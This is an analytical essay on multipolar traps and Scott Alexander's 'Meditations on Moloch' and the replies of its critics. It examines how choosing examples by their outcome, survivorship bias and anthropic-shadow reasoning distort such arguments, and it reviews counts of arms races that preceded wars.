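# Selective Examples in Arguments about Multipolar Traps

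## The argument from examples and who disputes it

In a multipolar trap, each competitor gains by sacrificing something they all value, so all end up worse off and none can stop alone. A common example is two hostile countries that keep buying missiles. Both governments would rather spend the money at home, but neither dares to disarm first. People who write about these traps also describe a race to the bottom, in which competitors match each other's sacrifices until a standard has fallen as far as it can.

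The idea owes most of its popularity to Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. His long and partly mystical essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) lists fourteen examples and concludes from them that competition, if left to run, will strip away everything people care about. Moloch is the god in the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers sacrifice their children to him. Alexander took him from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* as a symbol for multipolar traps, and the name stuck. In *“Moloch's bargain”?* (2025), a contributor to the linguistics blog Language Log wondered why a paper about AI had Moloch in its title. The paper's bibliography lists Alexander's essay.

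### A lake with a thousand fish farms

The best-known example is invented. Its numbers come from Slate Star Codex's *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a repost of a critique of libertarianism that Alexander had written about five years earlier. He warned readers that it no longer fully matched his views, though he did not think any of it was false.

In one hypothetical example, a lake has a thousand identical fish farms, each owned by a different company. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month. When all thousand farms pollute, none of them makes any money. Then someone invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If every farm uses one, each earns $700 a month.

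In Alexander's example, an owner named Steve gets tired of paying for his filter and switches it off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he now earns $999. His waste also costs each of the other 999 owners $1, so they earn $699. They notice, and some of them switch off their filters too. When *k* farms run no filter, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*, which makes it easy to calculate earnings at each stage as the lake gets more polluted.

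| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $700 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 |
| 999 | $1 | −$299 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – |

An owner who switches off his filter gains $299 a month, however many others have done the same. Once more than 300 farms have switched off, the polluters earn less than the $700 they started with, but none of them would gain by switching back on alone. If every farm pollutes, all earn nothing, and an owner who turned his filter on alone would lose $299 a month. At least 301 owners would have to do it together to come out ahead, and with exactly 301 they would earn $1 each while the other 699 earned $301 each.

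Game theorists would recognise the lake as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting (not cooperating), whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The name comes from a story about two robbers in separate cells. A prosecutor offers to free either one who testifies against a partner who keeps silent. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so both confess and serve more time than if both had kept silent. The payoffs are ranked T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone, R (reward) is for joint cooperation, P (punishment) is for joint defection, and S is for being the only cooperator. On the lake they are $999, $700, $0 and −$299.

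The definition needs more care when there are more than two players. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives three conditions, which Molander proposed in 1992. Each extra cooperator must make everyone else better off, including defectors. Defecting must pay more than cooperating, however many others cooperate. The players' total earnings must rise with each extra cooperator. The lake meets all three, since one more filter adds $1 to every other farm's profit, leaves its owner $299 poorer and raises the farms' total profit by $700. Many situations that people call prisoner's dilemmas do not. The herdsmen in Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), who put too many cattle on a shared pasture, meet only a looser set of conditions, partly because an unused pasture is not the best outcome for anyone.

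The lake is a trap because the outcome in which everyone pollutes is stable. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI researchers, describes a trap in game theory terms as a bad Nash equilibrium, an outcome that no player can improve on by changing course alone. Its example is scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with one another while total funding stays the same.

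Alexander's solution for the lake is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anybody without a filter. He thinks a voluntary pact would fail because some owner, whom he calls Mike, would refuse to sign and earn $999 while the signatories earn $699, and the signatories would then leave. Dividing the lake into private plots wouldn't help either, because waste drifts from one plot to the next. Alexander adds that wild fisheries fail in the same way, and cites the collapse of Canada's northern cod. Unlike the lake example, this claim is about real fishing grounds, so data can test it.

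### Fourteen examples and one conclusion

Alexander introduces the first ten of his examples as real-world cases of multipolar traps. The last four he treats as a milder kind.

| | Example | What the competitors lose, as Alexander tells it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | The better outcome that both could have had | Game |
| 2 | Dollar auction | Up to $10 for a $1 bill | Game |
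| 3 | Fish farms | Clean water, and the profit that depends on it | Thought experiment |
| 4 | Rats on an island (the Malthusian trap) | Art, leisure, a comfortable population | Thought experiment |
| 5 | Capitalism | Decent wages and working conditions | Observed |
| 6 | Two-income trap | Time with children, financial security | Observed |
| 7 | Agriculture | The possibly happier life of hunter-gatherers | Observed |
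| 8 | Arms races | Money for health, schools, infrastructure | Observed |
| 9 | Cancer | The life of the body, and so of the cells | Observed |
| 10 | Governments luring business | Tax revenue and regulation | Observed |
| 11 | Education | Hiring and college choice on merit | Observed, milder |
| 12 | Science | Reliable statistical methods | Observed, milder |
| 13 | Government corruption | Money that goes to corporate welfare | Observed, milder |
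| 14 | Congress | The good of the nation as a whole | Observed, milder |

Four of the ten "real world" cases are invented. In a dollar auction, the highest bidder gets the dollar but the runner-up has to pay as well, so the two leaders keep raising to avoid losing their stakes, and the bids can go far above a dollar. In another case, rats arrive on an island full of food and breed until it can feed no more of them. After that, any group that gives up art to forage leaves slightly more offspring than the rest, and within some generations no rat makes art. The other six cases refer to things that exist, though some only loosely. The entry on capitalism, for instance, opens by asking the reader to imagine a sweatshop owner who would like to pay more and cannot.

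Alexander says that in examples 11 to 14, some outside force, usually social stigma, limits the competition, so there is no race to the bottom. The system keeps working at a fairly high level but wastes resources in ways everyone agrees it should not, as when governments keep subsidising corporations even though few people would defend the subsidies.

Alexander draws one principle from the list. In a competition to get more of one thing, a chance comes up to gain an edge by giving up something else. Those who take the chance prosper and those who refuse it die out, so in the end everyone has made the sacrifice and everyone's relative position is about what it was before. This repeats until "all other values that can be traded off have been". Alexander adds that the competition has to be intense enough, but he gives no way to tell intense competition from the ordinary sort before seeing how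 it turned out. Anybody who wants to test the principle needs one, because otherwise every competition that does no harm will count as not intense enough.

The single principle also hides a difference between the examples. The lake owners weigh their options and choose to pollute. The rats do not need to choose anything, because the foragers outbreed the artists, and a tumour grows in the same way. People in a trap that works by choice may escape it if they talk, or care a little about one another. Talking will not do much for the rats unless they can also enforce their agreements, because a group that ignores them takes over the island.

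### Four restraints

If the principle held without limit, everyone would already live at subsistence. Alexander explains why they do not with four restraints that keep competition from destroying a value.

Excess resources can hold off a multipolar trap for a time. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, so for a while they don't need to fight over it. Alexander thinks humanity now lives in such a period, which he calls the "dream time", a term from the economist Robin Hanson. Physical limits can also restrain a trap. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them, so competition in cruelty stops short of the worst conceivable treatment. Religious sects that hope to outbreed everyone else are limited by the nine months a pregnancy takes.

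Sometimes, too, competitors win by giving people what they want. Alexander's example is an Ethiopian coffee plantation that would cut every corner it could, but loses customers if its coffee is bad and workers if its conditions are bad. He stresses that these protections can easily fail. The plantation may find a pesticide that raises the yield but sickens customers who don't know about it. A baby boom may leave five applicants for each job, so that workers who quit are easy to replace. And no market pressure protects a rare bird on the plantation's land if neither customers nor workers care about birds.

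The fourth restraint is coordination, by which Alexander means agreements plus some way to enforce them. Governments, schools, guilds, religions and groups of friends who shun cheaters all supply it. He considers coordination the one good reason for the present state of affairs and the other three bad, in the sense that nobody should rely on them to last.

Alexander thinks technology will remove the restraints on multipolar traps. Stimulants and tracking devices already weaken the physical limits that protected slaves, and robots that need neither food nor sleep would remove those limits altogether. If engineers ever learn to copy minds, population could grow as fast as the hardware allowed and use up the spare resources. Machines that work better and more cheaply than people would cut the link between profit and human welfare, because firms would no longer need people as workers, and people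 without wages could buy little. Technology could either help or hinder coordination. The internet helps people organise, but it also helps them build untraceable markets that no authority can reach, and no agreement holds once an outsider has more power than all the parties to it. Alexander proposes a drastic remedy, a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress all competition permanently.

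He says that people today are unusually safe from traps, so his forecast depends on technology removing the restraints faster than coordination can compensate. He supports that step with imagined developments, several of them a long way off. Eight of the ten observed examples (all but agriculture and cancer) describe the present age, which he regards as the lucky exception.

### Three critics

José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, went through Alexander's list example by example in a long post whose bibliography dates from December 2015. He argues that Alexander has put several different problems under one name. In his view, some of the examples come from ignorance, some from irrationality or quirks of human biology, and only some from incentives that lead sensible people to a bad result. He cannot find the sacrifice that the principle calls for in the two games, because the prisoners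 and the bidders end up with less of what they were after and give up no separate value to get it. He also says the rats example goes beyond Malthus, who argued that a population grows until deaths match births and did not discuss rats abandoning art.

Ricón's objections to individual examples vary in strength. He points out that one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare and that people mostly meet the same partners repeatedly, which makes cooperation a stable outcome. He also cites an experiment in which actual prisoners often cooperated. This is a serious point against using the textbook game as a model of social life. On the dollar auction, he says that if one person explains the rules, nobody will bid. That works before the bidding opens, but it helps much less once two people have each bid ninety cents. He dismisses the cancer example, arguing that cells do not decide anything and that, if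 they did, they would have every reason to behave, since they die with the body. This objection fails because Alexander's principle requires only that the cells that multiply fastest take over. Ricón partly accepts other examples, calling the argument about arms races somewhat true and education one of the most trap-like cases on the list. He considers the case of governments competing for business ultimately an empirical question, although he thinks the evidence mostly goes against Alexander.

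Ricón discusses the fish farms in the most detail. He proposes that the owners sign a contract that binds nobody unless all thousand sign, and register it with a court that will fine anyone who later switches off a filter. This improves on the pact in Alexander's story, which Mike could refuse to sign and still earn $999. If he refuses Ricón's contract, it lapses, the lake stays polluted, and no owner earns anything, whereas signing earns him $700. Ricón acknowledges that an owner might demand a payment from each of the others for his signature, but answers that this would only move money around, since the lake's total profit would stay at $700,000. He says the court's treatment of such a demand should depend on whether the farms had a right to pollute in the first place.

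The contract would work in theory if the court were honest and none of the thousand owners were spiteful, confused or absent. It is also an agreement with an enforcement mechanism, which is what Alexander means by coordination. The two writers disagree about whether enforcement requires a king or only a court, and about how readily people will make such arrangements themselves. Both agree that the lake is a trap without enforcement.

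In December 2019 another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, replied with *Moloch Hasn't Won*, which summarises the fourteen scenarios and answers them with a list of counterexamples. He writes that repeated prisoner's dilemmas often end well and that dollar auctions have not spread across the internet. Capitalists seldom pay only the minimum wage, many families spend reasonable sums on housing, and foragers never quite died out. Military budgets tend to stay at a modest share of the economy, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. Most people die of something other than cancer, and local governments regularly pass rules that businesses dislike. He admits that his answer on education somewhat avoids the question, and he more or less gives up on Congress.

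Mowshowitz's explanation is that people who despair over such traps picture the world as if it were under perfect competition, meaning a market with very many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, complete information, no transport costs and no restrictions on trade. In such a market the price falls to the cost of making one more unit, and a seller who spends anything on kindness goes out of business. Hardly any real market meets these conditions, and a seller with some room to spare can keep a few values. He also argues that because good results this regular cannot be luck, we should study what keeps producing them.

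His list rightly moves the argument to how often the bad outcome happens. But he gives almost no figures, relying instead on words like "most" and "often", and he chose his cases to make a point, just as Alexander did. He also limits his conclusion, saying that the everyday resilience of human life would not be enough against a superintelligent AI or some other very powerful optimising process.

The third critic is the economist Robin Hanson, from whom Alexander took the idea of the "dream time". On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson takes Alexander to fear that competition will force our descendants to give up everything they value merely to exist, and says that Alexander has "no empirical or theoretical proof" of this. Hanson argues that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years, and creatures with brains for at least half a billion, without coming near to destroying all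 value. He judges that those creatures' lives, including some hundred billion human ones, have on average been worth living.

The record is long, but it bears on Alexander's forecast only indirectly, because nearly all of it comes from before the technologies that he expects to remove the restraints. Hanson also offers no measurement to support his judgement of "worth living on average". He and Alexander seem to differ, too, on what would count as a loss. Hanson says creatures have mostly managed to get what they wanted because their wants changed as their world did. Suppose that our descendants communicate by text so much that they lose interest in music and care about some other art instead. Hanson could accept that. Alexander, as Hanson reads him, could not, because he wants present human values to survive. If that reading is right, the two could agree on every fact about the future and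 still disagree about whether a multipolar trap had caused a loss.

Many readers told Hanson that he was taking Alexander too literally, and that the essay meant only that "bad equilibria are bad". In a note he later added to his post, Hanson replied that, on this reading, the essay expressed a mood well but gave no argument for handing the world to a single AI.

### Competition that restrains competition

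Alexander has since described a way out that is not among his four restraints. In *Studies On Slack* (Slate Star Codex, 2020), he asks readers to imagine a planet where a solar flare once an eon kills every animal without a magnetic shield. An animal needs 1% more energy to grow a shield, so between flares the unshielded animals outbreed the shielded ones, which almost disappear. The next flare then kills nearly everything. No single animal can prevent this, and no rule binds them all.

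A human body faces the same problem with its cells, any of which could gain by multiplying without limit, and mostly solves it. The cells share one genome, which includes instructions for damaged cells to destroy themselves and for an immune system that kills those that don't. Bodies with better rules against cancer leave more descendants, so the rules improve. Alexander sees the same two layers in cultures, universities and companies. A company, for example, needs staff rules that limit idleness and office politics if it is to beat its rivals. The ingredients are rules that bind the members, punishment that gives each member a reason to obey, and competition between groups that weeds out bad sets of rules. He says only that this may happen.

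Others have reached the same idea independently. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, a newcomer's post on the forum LessWrong, imagines a cooperative Athens that beats a quarrelsome Sparta and then, after a thousand gentle years, loses to much fiercer Macedonians. In this scenario, cooperation and ruthlessness both keep returning, and neither wins permanently.

This makes traps look less common than the 2014 essay suggests, since so much competition takes place inside something larger that is itself competing. It is less reassuring about the very long run. Bodies and firms have rivals, but the outermost system, whatever it turns out to be, has none whose success could select for better rules inside it. Hanson says in his post that his disagreement with Alexander is about exactly that outermost level.

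### Three claims

Much of the confusion in this dispute comes from treating three claims as one.

The weakest claim is that traps exist. Hanson's correspondents fell back on it when they said the essay meant only that bad equilibria are bad. None of the critics denies that traps exist. The fish farm example shows that a trap can arise even when everyone involved sees it coming. Showing that one has arisen requires only one well-documented real case.

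A much stronger claim is that traps are common, so that anyone who comes across a competitive setting (any situation in which several parties compete for something scarce) should expect a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz denies this outright. Ricón denies it for most of Alexander's list, and Alexander's own remarks about the dream time suggest that he would not insist on it for the present day. Examples cannot settle the dispute, however many either side offers, because the claim is about a proportion, and estimating it requires counting the settings where nothing went wrong as well as those where something did.

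The strongest claim is that traps win in the end, however often they win now. Alexander cares most about this claim, and Hanson attacks it most directly. Counting how often traps win today can't settle it, because Alexander expects the restraints to fail later, and institutions might improve. For now, we can check only whether the restraints have weakened where technology has already advanced, and whether coordination has kept up.

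## What hand-picked examples can and cannot show

Alexander already knew how each case had turned out when he put it on his list of traps, and his critics knew the same about the stable cases they listed in reply. Political scientists call choosing cases because they show the result to be explained "selection on the dependent variable", or selection on the outcome. It hides how often that result fails to occur. The standard text on the problem is Barbara Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990).

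### Choosing cases by how they turned out

Geddes, a political scientist, took her main example from the study of economic growth. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown so fast usually looked at Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, the government had tightly controlled workers during the years of fastest growth, so many of these scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. They also offered explanations, such as that a quiet workforce attracts foreign investors.

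They had not checked whether governments in slow-growing countries repressed labour just as hard. Geddes checked this by scoring each developing country from 1 (free unions, legal and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (unions banned or wholly under state control, no strikes, or severe violence against workers) and comparing the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982.

| Countries compared | Share of the variation in growth that repression accounts for |
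|---|---|
| Seven East Asian countries | 56% |
| Developing countries in general | 7% |
| Developing countries at least as advanced as South Korea | 1% |

The strong link in East Asia disappears in the wider sample, where the trend line slopes slightly the other way. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a comparison of two variables leaves out a great deal, but the five success stories had given no reason to believe it.

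Even if a scholar had picked the seven East Asian countries only for their location, the effect would have been much the same as picking them for their growth, because the region's countries grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. A writer on multipolar traps who took every example from industries notorious for sweatshops would make the same mistake without meaning to.

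In the argument about traps, the proposed cause is competition instead of labour repression. Alexander's list leaves out competitors who lose nothing they value, so it cannot give the base rate, the share of competitive settings of a given kind in which a race to the bottom occurs.

Cases chosen for their outcome can still test whether a condition is necessary for a trap, because a single trap without the condition refutes the claim. Settings that never became traps have no bearing on that question. Geddes's figures on revolutions show the difference. The sociologist Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from France, Russia and China, that foreign military pressure contributes to virtually all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at the Latin American countries with the social structure Skocpol's theory requires. She checked which of them had lost a war and also been invaded or lost territory,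 and whether a revolution followed within twenty years.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeated | 1 (Bolivia) | 7 |
| Not defeated in the previous 20 years | 2 (Mexico, Nicaragua) | All other cases |

Mexico and Nicaragua would be enough to refute the claim that revolutions never happen without a defeat. They do not refute Skocpol, because, as Geddes points out, she meant something much milder than defeat. But to find out how often defeat leads to revolution, we also need to count the seven defeats that led to none. In these countries, one defeat in eight led to revolution.

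A list of traps can refute a general claim about where traps occur. For example, one arms race between two countries, if it really was a trap, would refute the claim that races to the bottom happen only in crowded markets with many small sellers. It would not show how many rivalries between countries turn into arms races.

### Ten traps out of a thousand

If 5% of 1,000 competitive settings are traps, an author looking for examples has 50 to choose from. If half are traps, he has 500. He can find ten vivid ones in either case, so his ten examples barely help the reader tell which case is true. They do show that at least 1% of the settings are traps. They may show a little more if few traps make vivid examples. If only one in ten did, 50 traps would yield only five, and he could not find ten.

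The same ten stories would be overwhelming evidence that traps are common if the author had drawn ten settings at random and all of them had turned out to be traps. A random setting is ten times as likely to be a trap if the base rate is 50% than if it is 5%, so ten traps in a row would favour the higher rate by ten billion to one.

Alexander explained this problem a year after the Moloch essay, in a Slate Star Codex post called *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015). It opens with many true stories about cardiologists who performed needless surgery for money, harassed their staff or, in one case, hired a hitman to kill a rival. He then admits that he knows of no evidence that cardiologists are worse than anyone else, and that he chose them because one had recently shouted at him. The title refers to a fallacy that Alyssa Vance named. China has over a billion people, so if one in a thousand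 is a robber, a hostile writer can cite a million real Chinese robbers without showing that robbery is more common among Chinese people than among others.

Alexander also gives a case in which the stories and the rate supported opposite conclusions. In a 2015 poll, 58% of Americans said there was a war on police. By the figures he quotes, that year was on course to be the second safest for officers since 1887, measured by deliberate fatal shootings. He asks whether readers know how many police officers America has, since a given number of brutality stories means something very different if there are 100,000 officers than if there are a million. The equivalent question is harder to answer for traps, because nobody has a list of the world's competitive settings.

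A researcher can tell the two worlds apart with even a small random sample. Suppose she draws 20 of the 1,000 settings at random and finds 3 traps. There are 1,140 ways to choose which 3 of the 20 are the traps. We can treat the draws as independent, which is close enough when the sample is such a small part of the whole. Each of those ways then has probability *p*³ × (1 − *p*)¹⁷, where *p* is the base rate.

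| Base rate | Calculation | Chance of exactly 3 traps in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,140 × 0.05³ × 0.95¹⁷ | 5.96% |
| 15% | 1,140 × 0.15³ × 0.85¹⁷ | 24.3% |
| 30% | 1,140 × 0.30³ × 0.70¹⁷ | 7.16% |
| 50% | 1,140 × 0.50³ × 0.50¹⁷ | 0.109% |

Finding 3 traps in 20 cases is about 55 times as likely if the true rate is 5% as it is if the rate is 50%. A reader who began by thinking 50% ten times as probable as 5% should now think 5% more than five times as probable as 50%. But 20 cases give only a rough estimate of the rate. The sample fits 15% best, and it fits 5% about as well as 30%. With 12 traps in 80 cases, the same proportion, the odds for 15% over 30% would rise from about 3.4 to 1 to about 130 to 1.

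The critics fail the same test as Alexander. Even if 95% of competitive settings were traps, the other 5% would still supply 50 reassuring examples. Zvi Mowshowitz observes that kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break, that poison does not keep getting into the coffee, and that few states seize most of their people's wealth. A pessimist could counter with a kingdom that did expand until it broke, a poisoning, and a kleptocracy.

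Mowshowitz took most of his topics from Alexander, who had chosen them because they looked bad, so good news about them is stronger evidence than good news about topics Mowshowitz chose himself. Many of his entries are also claims about proportions, such as how most people die, so data could confirm or refute them. But he still chose which fact to report on each topic.

In Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, José Luis Ricón says that real people often solve prisoner's dilemmas. If the solved ones were never true prisoner's dilemmas, he argues, then true ones must be rare and so do not matter. Cooperation therefore supports his view however we classify the case. Alexander's argument requires competition to be intense enough, so he can similarly dismiss cases of cooperation by saying the competition was too weak. Either writer could avoid this problem by classifying cases before looking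 at their outcomes.

### What has dropped out of view

Even a complete count of today's competitive settings would underestimate how often traps form, because some of the worst have disappeared. Fleets leave a fishing ground once it is empty, bankrupt firms close, and neighbours absorb failed states. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 settings become traps, and that 200 of those 300 destroy themselves within a generation. A researcher who then surveys the remaining 800 settings finds 100 traps, or 12.5%, although 30% of the original settings became traps.

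Drawing conclusions only from cases that survived is survivorship bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the first description of it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who studied damage to aircraft in the Second World War. The planes that came back showed only the damage that a plane could survive. Similarly, communities that could not get most people to pitch in may have broken up, so Mowshowitz's statement that most communities manage it is less comforting than it sounds.

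Survivorship can also work in the opposite direction, because people remember spectacular collapses. Many more people have heard of Canada's northern cod than of any fishery that has been run well for a century. Small failures are forgotten while large ones become famous, so an informal impression could be wrong in either direction.

Teruji Thomas (2024) shows in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the strength of evidence from examples depends on when the researcher chose them. Suppose David seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet. None has had a fatal heart attack, but he has learned almost nothing about the diet, because he would have found ten such people even if it were quite unhealthy. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, he would have had good evidence for it. A study of fisheries should likewise start from a list made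 before anyone knew which would collapse.

### Three replies

A defender of Alexander can say that his examples illustrate a mechanism without implying how common it is. On this reading, a single polluted lake is enough to refute the claim that self-interest always serves the common good. The argument depends on whether the mechanism would work as described, so it doesn't need a base rate.

Some of Alexander's examples do worse on that test than others. He imagines a society in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must kill anyone who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rule. Everyone hates the rule but is afraid to break it. Ricón replies that somebody would complain over dinner, that their family would refuse to kill them, and that the news would spread from household to household until the system fell. He concedes that the trap would hold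 if people had no ties beyond the rules Alexander gives them, so the example is logically sound but leaves out family and friends.

Selection on the outcome matters even to people who care only about mechanisms. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, considers why it should worry researchers who do not care whether their findings generalise. Geddes's example suggests one reason. The scholars who linked repression to growth had a believable mechanism and five countries that fitted it, but the effect did not appear in the wider sample. A mechanism can be real but weak, or other forces may usually cancel it out. People also seldom stop at the mechanism. Anyone who reads about the fish farms and then expects two rival companies to behave the same way is making a claim about how common that behaviour is.

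Another reply is that Alexander was writing about a future in which the restraints have failed, so a low base rate today does not refute him. That is a fair answer to Mowshowitz's list, which describes only the present. The base rate is still useful if we compare it between settings where a restraint has already weakened and similar settings where it has held.

The result of that comparison over time can depend on where the series ends. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who suggested that Chile's inflation would come under control once the groups fighting over the national income saw that the fight was futile. His figures stopped in 1961, after inflation had dropped from 33% in 1959 to 5% in 1960 and 10% in 1961. Geddes extended them to 1972 and found no sign that anybody had learned this lesson. She attributed the two years of lower inflation to a conservative government's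 stabilisation policies. A writer who says that coordination is losing to technology, or beating it, could also be relying on a couple of unusual years. The forecast also needs a date and a named restraint, or no evidence could count against it.

The strongest reply is that if a single race to the bottom could kill everyone or permanently ruin the future, it hardly matters that thousands of others ended well. It is true that we can learn little about such a race from a price war between two bakeries. But the base rate among the few contests that could be fatal still matters. Suppose humanity faces five of them. If each has an independent 5% chance of ending in disaster, humanity gets through all five 77% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, it gets through 3% of the time. The relevant evidence is therefore about the most dangerous contests, including near misses and how rivals behaved as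 the stakes rose.

### Traps that leave nobody to count them

No historian will record a trap that killed everyone, so a count of such traps comes to zero however likely they were. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how this could bias estimates of the risk of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes and giant volcanic eruptions. In their example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 Earths, 500 have no eruption, 450 have one that kills everyone, and 50 have one and survive. Only one in eleven of the 550 Earths that still have people has an eruption in its past, so the true chance is 5.5 times higher than their history suggests. This factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and they conclude that we cannot use history to reliably estimate the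 risk of events that would certainly wipe us out.

Applied to competition, this would undercut Hanson's appeal to four billion years of life on Earth, because only a planet where life had survived could have produced anyone to make that appeal.

Thomas thinks the argument overlooks that long survival is itself evidence of low danger, because dangerous worlds seldom last. Suppose there are a million Earths where the chance of an eruption is one in two per period, and a million where it is one in eleven, and that people again survive one eruption in ten. After eleven periods, about 540 of the dangerous Earths will have had exactly one eruption and still have people, against about 38,600 of the safer ones. Anyone who finds that record should therefore favour the lower risk by about 72 to 1, if the two seemed equally likely beforehand. One head in eleven tosses would give the same odds in favour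 of a coin that lands heads one time in eleven over a fair coin. Thomas adds that a Martian who studied Earth's record would reach this conclusion without having to consider her own survival, and that people on Earth have no relevant evidence that she lacks.

Alexander joined a technical discussion of Eli Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper, and came away thinking that the effect might still exist if there are many planets and one accepts odd assumptions about which observers to count oneself among. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, worked through a case with two planets where the risk of catastrophe in each period is either 50% or 10%, and the two seem equally likely at first. For someone who has survived one period, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk to about 36%, and one contested rule for reasoning about observers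 lowers it only to about 38.5%. It would stay at 50% if survival were no evidence about the risk. Turchin accepts the effect in *A Pin and a Balloon* (2022), but still finds that in most plausible cases Earth has at least millions of habitable years ahead. He worries that a natural catastrophe may be overdue, so that a small human action could set it off.

Thomas's argument seems stronger, but it is less reassuring about traps than about volcanoes, because a short record of survival is weak evidence of safety and the technologies that Alexander fears are new. If a fatal trap had a 1% chance of occurring each year, humanity would still survive eighty years about 45% of the time, so eighty safe years could not rule out a risk that high.

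Most traps also leave survivors who can write about them, as when a fishery collapses or a firm goes under, so the missing-observers argument does not apply. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that researchers can partly correct the record of asteroid strikes by extrapolating from small craters to large ones. Researchers could extrapolate from counts of ordinary traps in the same way, as long as large traps resemble small ones. This assumption is less certain for traps than for asteroid strikes, because a trap that takes in the whole world has no outsider who could stop it.

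## Arms races and war

Alexander complains that arms races waste money that would have done more good in schools or hospitals. That could be true of every arms race even if none had ever ended in a war. Political scientists have put much of their effort into testing a different claim, that arms races lead to war. That claim is easier to test because historians mostly agree on which wars took place, while waste depends on what two rivals would have spent if they had trusted each other, which nobody can observe.

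### Counting the wars

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, checked whether each of 99 serious disputes between major powers had followed an arms race and whether it had become a war. To identify the races, he fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending, measured how fast it was rising before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' rates. He meant the product to be high only when both were arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. He also discussed what this result implied for the debate over SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range nuclear weapons that Americans were then arguing about.

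Critics found serious faults in the count. Because Wallace multiplied the two countries' rates of growth in spending, a one-sided build-up could count as a race. A country whose spending grows by 30% a year, facing one whose spending grows by 3%, scores 90, and so does a pair growing by 9% and 10%. Wallace never made his scores public, and nobody could reproduce them. He also counted each pair of opponents in the world wars as a separate case, so a war between three countries and four others can supply twelve examples of an arms race that ended in war. One of his pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the Second World War had been going on for years.

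Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, repeated the exercise for major powers between 1816 and 1970, changing both the coding and the index. Of 13 disputes that followed a mutual build-up, 3 became wars, compared with 9 of the 73 others. (His abstract gives 25% for the build-ups, but these counts give 23%.) If arms races made no difference, we would expect 13 × 12 ÷ 86 = 1.8 wars among the 13, and three or more would occur by chance about three times in ten. Diehl concluded that there was no apparent link between arms races and escalation. With only 13 disputes in the build-up group, though, he could easily have missed a real doubling of the risk.

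Susan Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the matter by running the measures of Diehl and of another critic, Horn, on more than one list of disputes. In one of these tests, 14 of 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, against 17 of 204 that did not. If there were no link, we would expect about 6 wars among the 53, and a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000. She found the link with every measure and list she used, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars changed little. She also found that many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as harmless were between countries that went to war with each other within five years.

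The widest count uses a data set that the political scientist Steven Miller made for teaching. It covers 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals, meaning pairs of states that see each other as threatening enemies. Miller (2025), in *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, avoids the words "arms race" and counts a build-up as mutual only if both rivals raised their military spending or personnel by at least 8% a year for at least three years (26% in total) and the historical evidence suggests that they were arming against each other. He left out build-ups that were only mobilisation for a war already under way, as between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944. A confrontation counts as a war if a cautious estimate puts the deaths at 1,000 or more. By these rules, 20 of the 95 confrontations that followed a mutual build-up became wars, as did 180 of the other 2,229.

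| Study | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one | Share of all the wars that followed an arms race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 23 of 26 (88%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 14 of 31 (45%) |
| Miller | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |

Wallace found that 82% of disputes that followed an arms race ended in war, but every later count puts the figure between 21% and 26%. That includes Diehl's, which people usually cite as finding no link between arms races and war. The later researchers differ mostly over how often disputes become wars without an arms race. On their figures, disputes that follow an arms race are roughly two to three times as likely as usual to end in war.

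Miller's table also gives an estimate of how many wars build-ups could explain, which the earlier debate mostly did not address. Only 4% of the confrontations followed a mutual build-up, and 180 of the 200 wars did not. Of the 95 confrontations that followed a build-up, 20 became wars, and about 8 would have done so even if build-ups carried no extra danger. The extra danger could therefore explain about 12 wars, or 6% of the total.

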